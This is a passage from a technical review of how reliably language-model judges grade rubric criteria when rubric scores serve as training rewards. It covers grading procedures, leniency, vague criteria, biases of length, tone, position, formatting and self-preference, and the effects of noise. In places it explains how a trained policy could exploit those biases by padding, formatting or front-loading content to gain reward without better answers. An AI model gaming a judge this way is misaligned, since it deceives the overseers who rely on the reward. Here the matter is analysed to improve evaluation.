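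On criteria about form (quantity, format and order), GPT-OSS-120B and o3-mini were both right about 87% of the time, compared with 78% for Qwen3-235B and 67% for GPT-4o. The first two models work through a problem before answering, which should help with counting and sorting. On criteria about quality, o3-mini was only one percentage point ahead of Qwen3-235B. Developers can grade many criteria about form without a language model, since a short program can count words or check the order of dates.

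### Long reports and coding sessions

Finding the relevant evidence takes more work when the answer runs to thousands of words. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces RuVerBench, a benchmark of 2,458 such cases. In 1,615 of them, the judge reads a research report that a model wrote after searching for sources. These reports average 7,100 tokens (words or pieces of words). In the other 843, the judge reads the full record of a model working on a software project, including its commands and their results. These records average 49,400 tokens. Two groups of people labeled every case independently and agreed on 90.4%, and the researchers settled the disagreements.

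| Grader | Research reports | Coding sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 89.8 | 74.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.9 | 77.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1 | 71.6 |
| Human annotators, average | 94.5 | 90.5 |

The scores are balanced accuracies, averaged over four categories of criteria in each domain. The human scores are somewhat inflated because the final labels come from the annotators' own verdicts. Judges with similar scores on reports have very different scores on coding sessions, so a test on short answers is a poor guide to choosing a judge for long ones. But length may not be the main reason for the drop. The coding criteria concern different things, such as whether the model called a tool with the right parameters, and the human annotators also did worse on them. A test that isolates the effect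 of length would need to present the same evidence in shorter and longer records.

Peng and colleagues read through the wrong verdicts and found that judges often accepted partial evidence. For example, one criterion required a table row to give a study's title, its F-test and its finding on industry diversification. Qwen3.5-27B marked it as met because the row gave the market, the period and the main conclusion. Judges also often added requirements of their own. One answer described GitHub's filters for code that matches public sources, but Claude Opus 4.7 marked the criterion as unmet because the answer didn't explicitly call them a necessary safeguard.

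The three strongest judges mostly made different mistakes. The errors of any two overlapped by an average of 16.1% on reports and 20.6% on coding sessions, and Peng and colleagues conclude that errors depend more on the judge than on the difficulty of the criterion. Still, some criteria seem to be hard for all three judges. If overlap means shared errors as a percentage of all errors that either judge makes, two judges that are each wrong 8% of the time, independently of each other, would overlap by only about 4%. Shared errors limit what developers can gain by combining judges.

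### One criterion per call or the whole list

A judge can grade each criterion in a separate call or all of them in one call. Pan and colleagues compared the two procedures, with and without having the judge write its reasons before giving a verdict.

| Procedure | Qwen2.5-32B, easy | Qwen2.5-32B, hard | GPT-4.1, easy | GPT-4.1, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole list, verdicts only | 66.0 | 49.0 | 69.1 | 50.5 |
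| Whole list, reasons first | 77.2 | 57.6 | 79.8 | 59.0 |
| One per call, verdicts only | 79.7 | 51.0 | 86.5 | 56.0 |
| One per call, reasons first | 88.0 | 62.8 | 95.7 | 63.2 |

Grading each criterion in a separate call scores higher in every comparison, but the large gaps on the easy subset come partly from how its cases were chosen and labeled. The subset contains cases where the four judges disagreed when they graded whole lists but agreed when they graded single criteria, and the single-criterion verdict became the label. GPT-4.1 was one of those judges, so its score of 95.7% largely measures how often it repeats its earlier verdicts. The hard subset gives a fairer comparison because the judges disagreed on its cases under both procedures. Separate calls add 2 to 5 points on that subset, and written reasons add 7 to 12.

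Both changes also bring judges closer together in the share of criteria they mark as met. Pan and colleagues had three judges grade the same answers by Qwen2.5-7B. When the judges graded the whole list of criteria at once without giving reasons, that share ranged from 55% with GPT-5.1 to 80% with GPT-4o. When they graded each criterion in a separate call and gave reasons, it ranged from 62% to 74%.

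Peng and colleagues' results suggest that grading each criterion in a separate call matters more for long records. On research reports, putting two to four criteria in a call changed scores by between −6.5 and +2.3 points, depending on the judge. On coding sessions, every judge's score fell with four or five criteria in a call, and one fell by 35 points. The sizes of these changes are uncertain because the researchers ran this comparison on only a fifth of their cases. If that fifth has the usual share of unmet criteria, it contains only about 29 unmet coding criteria, divided among four categories. One changed verdict on an unmet criterion would then move the overall score by almost 2 points.

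Another reason for separate calls is the halo effect, in which a grader's overall impression influences ratings that should be independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) grades criteria separately for this reason, citing research on the effect in human raters and on related effects in model judges. The effect is particularly harmful when the verdicts add up to a reward, because it pushes errors on different criteria in the same direction.

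Model judges may be no more prone to this than people are. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared the two on traits of student essays, using a statistic that rises when a grader's scores for separate traits move together too closely. On one set of essays, the judges ranged from 0.07 to 0.36, while two human raters had 0.36 and 0.47. On another set, the judges ranged from 0.27 to 0.58, while the human raters had 0.53 and 0.59. The traits were scored on a scale, so the result may not carry over to yes-or-no criteria. Separate calls only partly solve the problem, because the judge still reads the whole answer each time and can form an overall impression of it.

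Grading each criterion in a separate call takes more computation as the number of criteria grows. Grading five criteria on an average coding session means processing about 250,000 tokens instead of 50,000, unless the system can reuse its work on the shared text. Training adds to this because many responses must be graded at each update. *QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) graded every criterion separately while training on 128 questions per update, with eight responses to each. At five criteria per response, that comes to 5,120 calls per update, compared with 1,024 if each call graded a whole list.

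Grading each criterion in a separate call can also limit what goes into the rubric. When Zhang and colleagues trained a shopping assistant, they had 18 general criteria, covering faults such as repeated recommendations, but used only five in their main experiments because each needed its own call. With all 18, the rate of invented product identifiers had fallen from 7.7% to 5.5%. For short answers, grading the whole list in one call with written reasons may therefore be a sensible compromise, since reasons add more accuracy than separate calls do. For long coding records, the loss of accuracy from grading the list in one call looks too large to accept.

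### The judge's instructions and repeated votes

Peng and colleagues also tested two versions of the judge's instructions. In the flexible version, they told the judge to accept equivalent wording. In the strict version, they told it to mark a criterion as met only if the answer covered it explicitly and completely. On research reports, scores changed by at most 4 points. On coding sessions, the strict version raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 11.8 points and GPT-OSS-120B's by 8.5, but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2.

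The researchers conclude that weaker judges are more sensitive to instructions, but Kimi K2.6 was sensitive to them despite being the best of the six judges in this test on coding sessions. Strict instructions may instead help a judge that is too lenient and hurt one that is already strict. Either way, instructions that improve one judge can make another worse, so developers have to test them on the judge they intend to use.

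A judge that samples its output can also give different verdicts on the same case, so one remedy is to ask it several times and take the majority. If each call is right with probability $p$ and the calls are independent, the majority of $k$ calls, with $k$ odd, is right with probability

$$P_k=\sum_{j=(k+1)/2}^{k}\binom{k}{j}p^j(1-p)^{k-j}$$

If a judge grades a criterion correctly 70% of the time, taking the majority of five votes raises its accuracy to 84%. If it is right only 30% of the time, the same procedure lowers its accuracy to 16%. Voting therefore reduces variation between calls but makes the judge's usual mistakes more consistent.

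In the tests by Peng and colleagues, most of the benefit came from the first three to five votes. Five votes added at most 1.1 points on research reports and 4.3 on coding sessions. On coding sessions, GPT-OSS-120B got worse with more votes, and after nine it scored 3.6 points below its single-call score. Most of its nine runs gave the wrong verdict on 19.8% of those criteria, so the majority verdict was also wrong, and more votes from the same judge can't correct it.

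### Strict and lenient judges

Zhang and colleagues had people check 100 verdicts on criteria from their training data.

| Judge | Agreement with people | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 1 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83% | 15 | 2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 83% | 16 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81% | 1 | 18 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 75% | 25 | 0 |

Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 agree with human annotators about equally often, but nearly all of one judge's errors are too lenient and nearly all of the other's are too strict. The sample is small, but errors this one-sided are very unlikely to be due to chance. The annotators saw the judges' verdicts and reasons before deciding, which may have raised the agreement.

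However, a model's leniency varies with the kind of task. In the error analysis by Peng and colleagues, GPT-5.4 graded coding sessions strictly and research reports leniently, while Claude Opus 4.7 did the opposite. A correction that developers estimate on one kind of task may therefore be wrong for another.

Leniency that raises the scores of all responses to a prompt equally doesn't change GRPO's advantages. This may be why Zhang and colleagues found little difference when they trained the same model with three judges. On ArenaHard's hard prompts, the model scored 68.6 before training, 71.2 after training with Qwen3-235B as the judge, and 70.4 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, although one of these judges tends to be lenient and the other strict. The researchers had written the criteria for those runs to be easy to grade, so the choice of judge may matter more with an ordinary rubric.

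### Vague, compound and subjective criteria

Some criteria are hard to grade because of how people or models wrote them. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, present a classification of nine such faults called RIFT, which they developed from expert critiques of 85 rubrics. Three of the faults make verdicts hard to reproduce:

- **Subjective language**, as in "The summary is clear and sufficiently detailed", with no account of what counts as clear or sufficient.
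- **Missing grounds for checking**, as in "Totals are correct" for 30 invoices, when the rubric doesn't give the right totals.
- **Compound criteria**, such as a single 10-point item for a summary that is "clear, accurate, comprehensive, concise, and engaging".

A judge has to fill each gap by supplying a standard, the right answer, or a rule for grading an answer that is accurate but dull, and different judges will do this differently. The other six faults are specification errors, which include missing requirements, needless strictness and weights that don't match importance. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) applies a version of the same classification to medical benchmarks.

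Language models can be poor at finding faults in rubrics. Aich and colleagues inserted known faults into rubrics written by human experts and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to name them. It was right in 56.7% of cases. It missed the fault in all 60 rubrics whose criteria lacked grounds for checking, and recognized only 18% of the intact rubrics as sound. Automatic quality scores can also favor bad wording. Merging two criteria into one raised a rubric's average relevance score, because a compound criterion touches on more of the task. The study measured the quality of rubrics, so it doesn't show how many wrong verdicts each fault causes.

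Benchmarks of judges tend to leave out such criteria. Before collecting labels, Peng and colleagues removed about 6% of their source criteria as ambiguous or impossible to verify, including one that required the "most up-to-date" information without giving a date. Their scores above 90% therefore measure how well judges grade well-written criteria.

Zhang and colleagues come closest to measuring how a criterion's wording affects verdicts. They distinguish criteria that contain the answer from criteria that leave the judge to work it out. For example, "The response explains that water expands when freezing due to hydrogen bonding" contains the answer, while a criterion that asks for a scientifically accurate explanation of why water expands does not. They measured how well four judges agreed with Claude Sonnet 4, and the average kappa was 0.72 on criteria that contain the answer and 0.61 on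 the others. All four judges showed the difference, but only 59 of the 5,386 criteria left the answer to the judge. Claude Sonnet 4's verdicts could also be wrong, so kappa here measures agreement between models rather than accuracy.

Open questions make precise criteria harder to write. Zhang and colleagues sampled four responses to each question and counted a question as more open when its responses overlapped less. Judges disagreed on 12.1% of verdicts for the most closed quarter of questions and on 17.6% for the most open quarter. The trend is statistically clear but weak, with a rank correlation of 0.104, so openness predicts little about how much judges will disagree on any single question. The figures don't separate the effect of vaguer criteria from the effect of more varied responses.

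### Rewriting a vague criterion

Suppose the rubric for the bicarbonate question had a 6-point criterion that read "Explains the dosing plan clearly, accurately and with appropriate caution". It is compound, and none of its three parts tells the judge what to look for. An author could replace it with three criteria worth 2 points each:

- states that 150 mEq is only part of the 780 mEq that the formula gives
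- names at least one danger of rapid overcorrection, such as low potassium or blood that becomes too alkaline
- advises measuring the blood's acidity again before giving more

The judge can now check each point against the text. An answer that covers the partial dose and the danger but not the new measurement earns 4 points. Under the old criterion, a lenient judge would have given it 6 and a strict one 0.

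The new version no longer rewards clarity. An answer can earn all 6 points with three disconnected sentences that a nurse would struggle to follow, and a policy in training may learn to write that way. The old criterion also required an answer to get everything right, whereas now an answer can get the dose wrong and still earn 4 points for its warnings.

Specific criteria can also exclude good answers. An answer that says to stop the infusion at a target acidity guards against overcorrection, but a strict judge may give it nothing for the third criterion. Zhang and colleagues describe a programming task in which the rubric required the code to set up a form in one particular function. All four sampled responses failed because they used a different, equally valid method. Such a criterion is easy to grade correctly, but it provides no training signal for GRPO when every response fails it. A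 rubric's author can reduce these problems by listing acceptable alternatives, giving essential points more weight, and keeping a separate criterion for clarity with a low weight, since judges will grade clarity less consistently.

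## Biases toward length, confident tone, position and the judge's own style

Some grading errors depend on features unrelated to the criterion, such as the answer's length, its tone, the order of items in the judge's prompt, or which model wrote the text. These errors are all systematic, but the policy controls only some of the features that cause them. It can exploit a judge that credits long or confident answers by writing that way, but it can't change the order in which the prompt lists the criteria.

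Researchers first measured these biases in pairwise judging, where a model reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues introduced MT-Bench, a set of conversational test questions, and found that strong judges matched human preferences more than 80% of the time. They also found that judges could favor longer answers, answers in a particular position, and their own answers. In 2024, Dubois and colleagues added a statistical correction for length to AlpacaEval, a benchmark that ranks models by pairwise wins. Many newer studies use pairwise judging, so their results may not apply to a judge that marks single criteria as met or not met.

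### Deserved and undeserved credit for length

Longer answers often deserve higher rubric scores, because most criteria require particular content and a longer answer has room for more of it. If response B to the bicarbonate question added a sentence explaining why the first dose is only partial, it would meet another criterion and earn 4 more points. Repeating its calculation in the same number of words should earn nothing extra.

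Scores alone can't distinguish these cases. Let $m$ be the share of criteria that answers truly meet, $t$ the share of met criteria that the judge marks as met, and $f$ the false positive rate. The judge then marks this share of all criteria as met:

$$s = m\,t+(1-m)\,f$$

At the rough rates given earlier for GPT-4o-mini on medical criteria, $t$ = 77% and $f$ = 15%, the judge marks 34% of criteria as met when answers truly meet 30%. If answers twice as long truly meet 40%, the judge marks 40% as met, and the longer answers deserve their extra credit. If the extra text is padding, the answers still meet only 30%. But if that padding raises the false positive rate $f$ to 24%, the judge also marks 40% as met, and all of the extra credit is false.

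A correlation between length and score is weak evidence of bias, because longer answers may also be better. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered 620 questions from practicing physicians. The same models then scored every answer from 0 to 5 on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness, and ranked the eight answers to each question. After adjustment for the question, the judge, the answer's position in the list and the model that wrote it, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average. In simulated consultations of four to eight turns, the difference was 2.7 to 3.0 places. Some of this credit is probably deserved, since completeness is one of the five criteria, but it is unclear how much because physicians had not finished their own review of the answers.

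People also give longer texts higher scores. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) compared human raters with Llama-3.1-70B on student essays that received a single overall score. The correlation between length and score was 0.71 for people and 0.47 for the model. On another set of essays, the model's scores correlated with length somewhat more strongly than people's did. The paper interprets the lower correlation on the first set as a sign that the model keeps to the rubric's content. But random grading errors would also lower the correlation, so the model may have graded those essays less consistently.

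### Adding words without adding content

A matched edit can separate deserved from undeserved credit. Researchers take an answer, add words but no new content, and have the judge grade both versions. Because $m$ stays the same, any change in the score comes from the judge's error rates:

$$\Delta s = m\,\Delta t+(1-m)\,\Delta f$$

Restating a point in a response can change the judge's verdict on a criterion from unmet to met. The change is false credit if the response doesn't meet the criterion, but it can be a real improvement if the response does, because the repetition may help the judge find something it had missed. Counting changed verdicts separately for met and unmet criteria shows which has happened.

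A test for length bias must lengthen answers without adding content. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) uses GPT-4o to lengthen only the worse answer in each pair, by about half, so a judge that favors length will choose the wrong answer more often. The instructions allow redundant phrasing, restated examples and elaboration of existing claims, but no new facts or arguments. Even under these rules, an elaboration can make a point clearer, so a slight preference for the padded version isn't always a mistake.

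Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five judges on 50 pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long but with no new facts, so an unbiased judge would call a tie. The table shows the share of pairs in which each judge chose the longer version minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. The last column uses the same measure for pairs with identical content, where one answer is in plain prose and the other has markdown formatting such as headings and lists.

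| Judge | Longer over shorter | Formatted over plain |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

With only 50 pairs, the margin of error on length can reach 0.28, so only Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly favor longer answers. In 25 other pairs, Soumik paired a complete answer with a copy cut to about 40% of its length. Each of the five judges chose the complete version in 88% to 100% of these pairs. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 can therefore recognize missing content without rewarding filler. The test is less informative about Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro, because a judge that always chose the longer answer would also get these pairs right.

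Soumik tried several changes to the judging procedure, including a rubric that had the judge score both answers on five criteria before choosing. None reduced the preference for length in every model. However, the judge could ignore its scores when choosing, whereas in rubric training the verdicts determine the reward.

*Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no length bias in 21 judges on MT-Bench, with no value above 0.011. This result isn't directly comparable with Soumik's because the studies use different measures, but the test material may also matter. Pairs of MT-Bench answers usually differ in content as well as length, while Soumik's pairs have nearly the same content. A judge may rely on length only when neither answer is clearly better. The responses in a GRPO group may often be close in quality, so Soumik's test is probably the better guide to what happens in training.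 *Reliability without Validity* warns against generalizing from its single rubric and its one measure of length.

Padding also had little effect in a test where a scoring system graded answers individually. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) added text to written answers that averaged 54 words. Adding a statement of the skill the question tests made the answers 14% longer, and adding a rephrased version of the scenario made them 77% longer. Neither changed the average score by more than 0.01 standard deviations. Duplicating the whole answer lowered scores, and adding relevant new information raised them.

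None of these experiments had judges decide whether a padded answer met each criterion separately. Padding should earn less false credit when the criteria are specific, because the judge has to find particular content. But Peng and colleagues found that judges often accept partial evidence, and a longer answer has more passages that come close to meeting a criterion. So padding could still produce false positives, especially on vague criteria.

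A rubric can also penalize excess length directly, but judges may grade that criterion badly. Rao and Callison-Burch had Gemini 3 Flash classify the length of 100 synthetic chatbot answers. Its overall accuracy was 81%, but it recognized only 14% of the answers labeled as too long, compared with 70% of those labeled as too short. A more precise definition might help. The scale in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) runs from 0 to 4, and a judge may give a 3 or 4 only if it can point to passages that repeat information from elsewhere in the answer. A long answer in which every part adds something useful gets a 2, so the scale penalizes repetition but not useful extra content.

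### Hedged and confident answers

Researchers can also test whether a judge reacts to tone by adding a phrase such as "I'm not certain, but" or "Without doubt" and leaving the rest of the answer unchanged. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, a benchmark that checks whether such phrases affect a judge's verdict when the correctness of the answer stays the same. Most judges were biased against answers with these phrases, more strongly when the phrase expressed doubt than when it expressed certainty. They therefore seemed to favor plain statements, which isn't quite the same as favoring a confident tone.

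EMBER tested judges from 2024 or earlier and didn't test verdicts on individual rubric criteria, so its results may not hold for current judges or for narrow criteria. The paper argues that judges biased against hedged answers may be poor substitutes for human evaluators, but people may also trust hedged answers less. If they do, a biased judge could agree well with human labels and still be wrong about the content.

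How a judge should treat hedging depends on the criterion. For example, the criterion "recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours" is about the dose, so an answer that recommends "probably around 150 mEq" over that time still meets it. A judge that rejects this wording produces a false negative, which would lower response B's reward from 0.73 to 0.40. Training would then favor dropping "probably", whether or not the doubt was justified.

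Other criteria make caution part of the right answer. One of the rewritten bicarbonate criteria in the previous section requires measuring the blood's acidity again before giving more bicarbonate, because the first measurement doesn't show how much the patient will need. HealthBench also includes cases where medical knowledge is uncertain, and an answer that flatly states one conclusion may deserve to lose points. But a bare "with caution", as in response D, isn't enough.

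Criteria about uncertainty are easier to grade if they name the uncertain point. A judge grading "Expresses appropriate uncertainty" has to decide how much is appropriate, but it can look for a specific statement if the criterion is "States that the total dose depends on the next blood test." The specific wording also makes it harder for the policy to earn the points by adding "this may vary" to every sentence.

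A fair test of tone has to treat criteria about uncertainty separately, because adding or removing a hedge can change whether an answer meets them. Researchers need to relabel these criteria after the edit or leave them out. Verdicts on all other criteria should stay the same. The test should also include phrases that express certainty, because otherwise a judge that penalizes any unnecessary phrase could appear biased specifically against hedges.

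### The order of answers, score options and criteria

In pairwise judging, position bias means the order of the answers affects the verdict. The effect seems small in recent judges. When Soumik showed five judges two identical answers, the shares choosing the first and the second differed by at most 4 percentage points.

The usual remedy for position bias is to grade each pair twice, in both orders, and record a tie if the verdicts differ. On MT-Bench, this raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with people by 4.7 points. On LLMBar, where one answer in each pair is clearly better, it lowered the accuracy of all five judges by 1.5 to 11 points because it turned correct verdicts into ties. Order can also bias rubric scores if the judge reads several answers at once. *Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation* (2026) therefore scores two answers in both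 orders and averages the results. Order can't affect the verdict if the judge reads one answer at a time.

But the prompt still lists criteria and score options in some order. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of both orders with six open models. In the main experiment, a judge read one text and chose among descriptions of the scores 1 to 5. The descriptions appeared in ten orders, with each score appearing twice in every position, so a judge without position bias would choose each position 20% of the time.

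| Judge | First of five chosen | Last of five chosen | Difference with two options | Average gap from criterion order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.8% | 16.8% | 3.5 points | 0.23 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 21.1% | 4.9 points | 0.30 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.9% | 23.7% | 9.8 points | 0.53 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18.4% | 22.9% | 9.6 points | 0.39 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 21.6% | 24.3% | 16.8 points | 0.21 |
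| Gemma-3-27B | 11.5% | 31.4% | 17.2 points | 0.43 |

The two-option column shows averages over four datasets, and the other columns show results for news summaries. Even with the same prompts, some judges favor the first option and others the last. GPT-OSS-120B has almost no position bias when choosing among five options.

The two-option result is the closest to a choice between met and not met. Let $a$ be the share of answers that get the higher score when the prompt lists that score first, and $b$ the share when the prompt lists it second. Over both orders, the judge chooses the first position in $(a+1-b)/2$ of cases and the second in the rest. The difference between these two shares is $a-b$, which is also the change in the share of high scores when the options are reversed. For Gemma-3-27B, reversing the options would therefore change the share of high scores by about 17 percentage points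 on average.

Position bias may have a smaller effect on an ordinary rubric than in Xu and colleagues' two-option version, which kept only two of the five original score descriptions. A middling answer may fit neither description well, which gives position bias more influence. This happens less often with a specific criterion. Still, always listing "met" first in the prompt could make one judge more lenient and another stricter, mostly on borderline criteria.

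Xu and colleagues also had judges score all the criteria for a text in one call, using six criteria for stories and four for news summaries. They varied the order of the criteria and kept each criterion's scale the same. A criterion's position had a statistically significant effect on its score in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion. The last column of the table gives the average difference between a criterion's best and worst positions, in points on a five-point scale. The largest difference for a single criterion was 0.80 points, for Qwen3.5-9B. Grading each criterion in its own call removes this bias, because the prompt no longer lists several criteria.

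Shuffling the order of the options once for each judgment stops the bias from always favoring the same option, which turns a systematic error into a random one, but it doesn't make individual verdicts more accurate. Improving a score takes several judgments of the same text in different orders. Averaging over ten orders of the score options improved the correlation with human ratings in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, by up to 0.083, compared with ten judgments in a fixed order. Random orders worked about as well as balanced ones. For the judges that benefited, three orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement.

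Showing the judges the options in three different orders triples the number of calls. Changing the prompt takes fewer calls but removes only part of the position bias. Telling the judges to ignore the order of the options had almost no effect, while showing them two worked examples, one at each end of the scale, reduced the bias by about a third.

The benefit of shuffling is less clear in a test where the judge graded each criterion in a separate call. When Rao and Callison-Burch stopped shuffling the options, accuracy changed by −0.4 points for Gemini 3 Flash, −4.3 for GPT-5.4-nano and +4.6 for Llama-3.1-8B. They ran each configuration only once, on 480 verdicts, so chance could explain differences of this size. Only one of their six criteria had a yes-or-no answer.

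Xu and colleagues also tested whether the order of score options affects how answers rank, which matters more for GRPO than their absolute scores. Switching from a fixed order to an average over balanced orders changed the best of four answers on 15% to 41% of prompts. Position bias may explain only part of this. With a fixed order, a judge gives nearly the same whole-number score each time, so several answers are likely to tie. Averaging over different orders can break those ties even if the judge doesn't favor any position. This would help explain why GPT-OSS-120B still changed its top answer on 21% to 38% of prompts, despite having almost no position bias among five options.

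Position can also mean where the relevant passage appears in a long response. Neither the experiments by Xu and colleagues nor the comparisons of reports and coding sessions by Peng and colleagues test this. A direct test would place the same sentence at the beginning, middle and end of a response and compare the verdicts on the criterion it meets. This bias could affect training more than bias from the order of score options, because the policy controls where its sentences go. If a judge tends to miss evidence in the middle, the policy could get a higher reward by moving key points to the opening, without improving their content.

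### Formatting and the judge's own style

Formatting affected most of Soumik's judges more than length did. Four of the five strongly favored answers with markdown formatting over plain prose with the same content. On a sample of 30 pairs, two people chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, compared with 73% to 97% for those four judges and 53% for GPT-4o. The human sample is small, but it suggests that better readability doesn't fully explain the judges' preference. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the bias from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4. These judges compared whole answers, so the result doesn't show how formatting affects a verdict on a single criterion, such as the recommended dose. To study formatting during training, Wang and colleagues deliberately added a preference for a particular format to the reward.

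Judges also tend to favor answers by their own model or related models. Ansari and colleagues measured this by comparing how different judges ranked the same unlabeled answer, so that its quality was fixed. With a rubric, a judge ranked its own model's answer an average of 1.22 places higher than the other judges did, compared with 1.26 places without one. Revealing which model had written each answer slightly weakened the effect, so the judges were probably responding to familiar style or content rather than to the model's name.

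Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) found in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* that rubrics reduce self-preference compared with pairwise judging, but not compared with giving each answer a single score. Differences in design probably explain much of the apparent conflict with Ansari and colleagues' results. Pombal and colleagues calculated scores from yes-or-no verdicts. Ansari and colleagues had judges score the criteria and also rank the answers, but the ranking didn't have to follow the scores. The Ansari experiment therefore shows that a rubric in the prompt doesn't remove self-preference from an overall ranking, but it doesn't show how much a score built from separate verdicts would reduce it.

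Pombal and colleagues measured self-preference on single criteria by dividing a judge's false positive rate on its own answers by its average false positive rate on answers from unrelated model families. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On formal instructions that a program can check, such as avoiding commas, most of the 12 judges had ratios between 1 and 1.5, and only two were clearly above 1. The effect was much larger when judges decided whether a program would pass particular tests. GPT-5's ratio was 20, although 97% of its verdicts were right.

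Shared mistakes could explain part of that result, since GPT-5 may misinterpret a problem in the same way when it writes a program and when it grades it. Pombal and colleagues controlled for difficulty by grouping programs on which the judges had similar average accuracy. GPT-5's ratio remained between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups and fell to zero in the easiest one. This control doesn't rule out mistakes that are particular to GPT-5. The cause makes little difference for training, because in either case the judge credits work that fails the criterion.

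On HealthBench, the ratios ranged from 0.71 to 1.54, so some judges were harder on their own answers than on those of other models. After adjustment for its general leniency, GPT-5 scored itself 4.6 points out of 100 higher than a majority vote of five models did. Self-preference affected negatively weighted criteria and criteria on communication or emergency referrals more than criteria on accuracy. Using a panel of judges from different model families reduced self-preference on the formal instructions but didn't eliminate it.

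If a judge favors all of a policy's responses equally, GRPO's advantages don't change. But self-preference can still affect training if some responses resemble the judge's own style more than others, or if the judge overlooks mistakes that it and the policy both tend to make.

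## What random grading error does to the reward and to training

Besides the systematic errors caused by length, formatting and familiar style, judges make random errors, which a policy can't learn to trigger. Under idealized conditions, random errors in a single yes-or-no reward only slow training down. They can also change what the policy learns when there are several criteria, a fixed number of updates or a KL penalty.

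### How noise changes a rubric's weights

Let $g_k$ be 1 if a response truly meets criterion $k$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $\tilde g_k$ be the judge's verdict. The judge marks the criterion as met with probability $f_k$, its false positive rate, if the response fails it, and with probability $1-n_k$ if the response meets it, where $n_k$ is the false negative rate. One line covers both cases:

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde g_k \mid g_k]=f_k+J_k\,g_k,\qquad J_k=1-f_k-n_k$$

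Gupta and Joshi give this formula for a single reward. For a rubric with positive weights $w_k$ that add up to $W$, the expected training reward is then

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde R]=\frac{1}{W}\sum_k w_k f_k+\frac{1}{W}\sum_k w_k J_k\,g_k$$

The first sum is the same for every response to the prompt, so it disappears when GRPO subtracts the group's average. In the second sum, each weight $w_k$ has become $w_k J_k$. Negative weights shrink in the same way as positive ones.

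The scaling factor predates rubric training. *Policy Learning Using Weak Supervision* (2020) subtracts a second noisy reward, sampled at random from other situations, and shows that the result is on average the true reward scaled by J, which is one minus the sum of the two error rates. Subtracting the group average in GRPO has much the same effect.

If J is the same for every criterion, all the weights shrink by the same factor and the criteria keep their relative importance. If J differs between criteria, their relative importance changes. Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for correctness and 3 for completeness. Correctness is hard to check, and the judge has a false positive rate of 0.35 and a false negative rate of 0.25, so J is 0.4. Completeness is easy to check, and both rates are 0.05, so J is 0.9. The effective weights are 5 × 0.4 = 2.0 for correctness and 3 × 0.9 = 2.7 for completeness.

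| Response | Points with correct verdicts | Expected points from the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and complete | 8 | 6.6 |
| Correct but incomplete | 5 | 3.9 |
| Complete but incorrect | 3 | 4.6 |
| Neither | 0 | 1.9 |

The rubric was meant to favor a correct but incomplete answer over a complete but incorrect one, but with these grading errors, training on average favors the incorrect one. This result is a derivation rather than a reported experiment. None of the flip experiments described below tests it, because they use a single yes-or-no reward or give every test the same error rates.

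An answer that is both correct and complete still scores highest, so the reversal matters only when the policy can't produce one. A length limit can prevent it, and so can the policy's own abilities, since a small model may add missing sections more easily than it fixes a calculation. If a criterion's J is negative, its effective weight is negative too. A 4-point criterion with a J of −0.1 has an effective weight of −0.4, so the policy loses reward on average by meeting it. Dividing each weight by its criterion's J would restore the intended priorities, but it requires good estimates of the error rates and magnifies the noise in the least reliable verdicts.

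### Why ten verdicts can be worth fewer than three

Expected values hide how much individual scores scatter. Averaging several verdicts reduces the scatter, but only the part that the verdicts don't share. If each of $K$ verdicts has variance $v$ and any two have correlation $r$ in their errors, the variance of the average is

$$v\,\frac{1+(K-1)\,r}{K}$$

Averaging ten independent verdicts cuts the variance to a tenth of a single verdict's. If the verdicts have a correlation of 0.3, averaging ten cuts the variance only to 0.37 of a single verdict's, the same as averaging about 2.7 independent verdicts. Adding more verdicts with that correlation can never reduce the variance more than about 3.3 independent verdicts would. Real judges may be more closely correlated. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models used as judges were equivalent to about two independent votes, which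 implies a correlation of about 0.44 if the study counts votes the same way.

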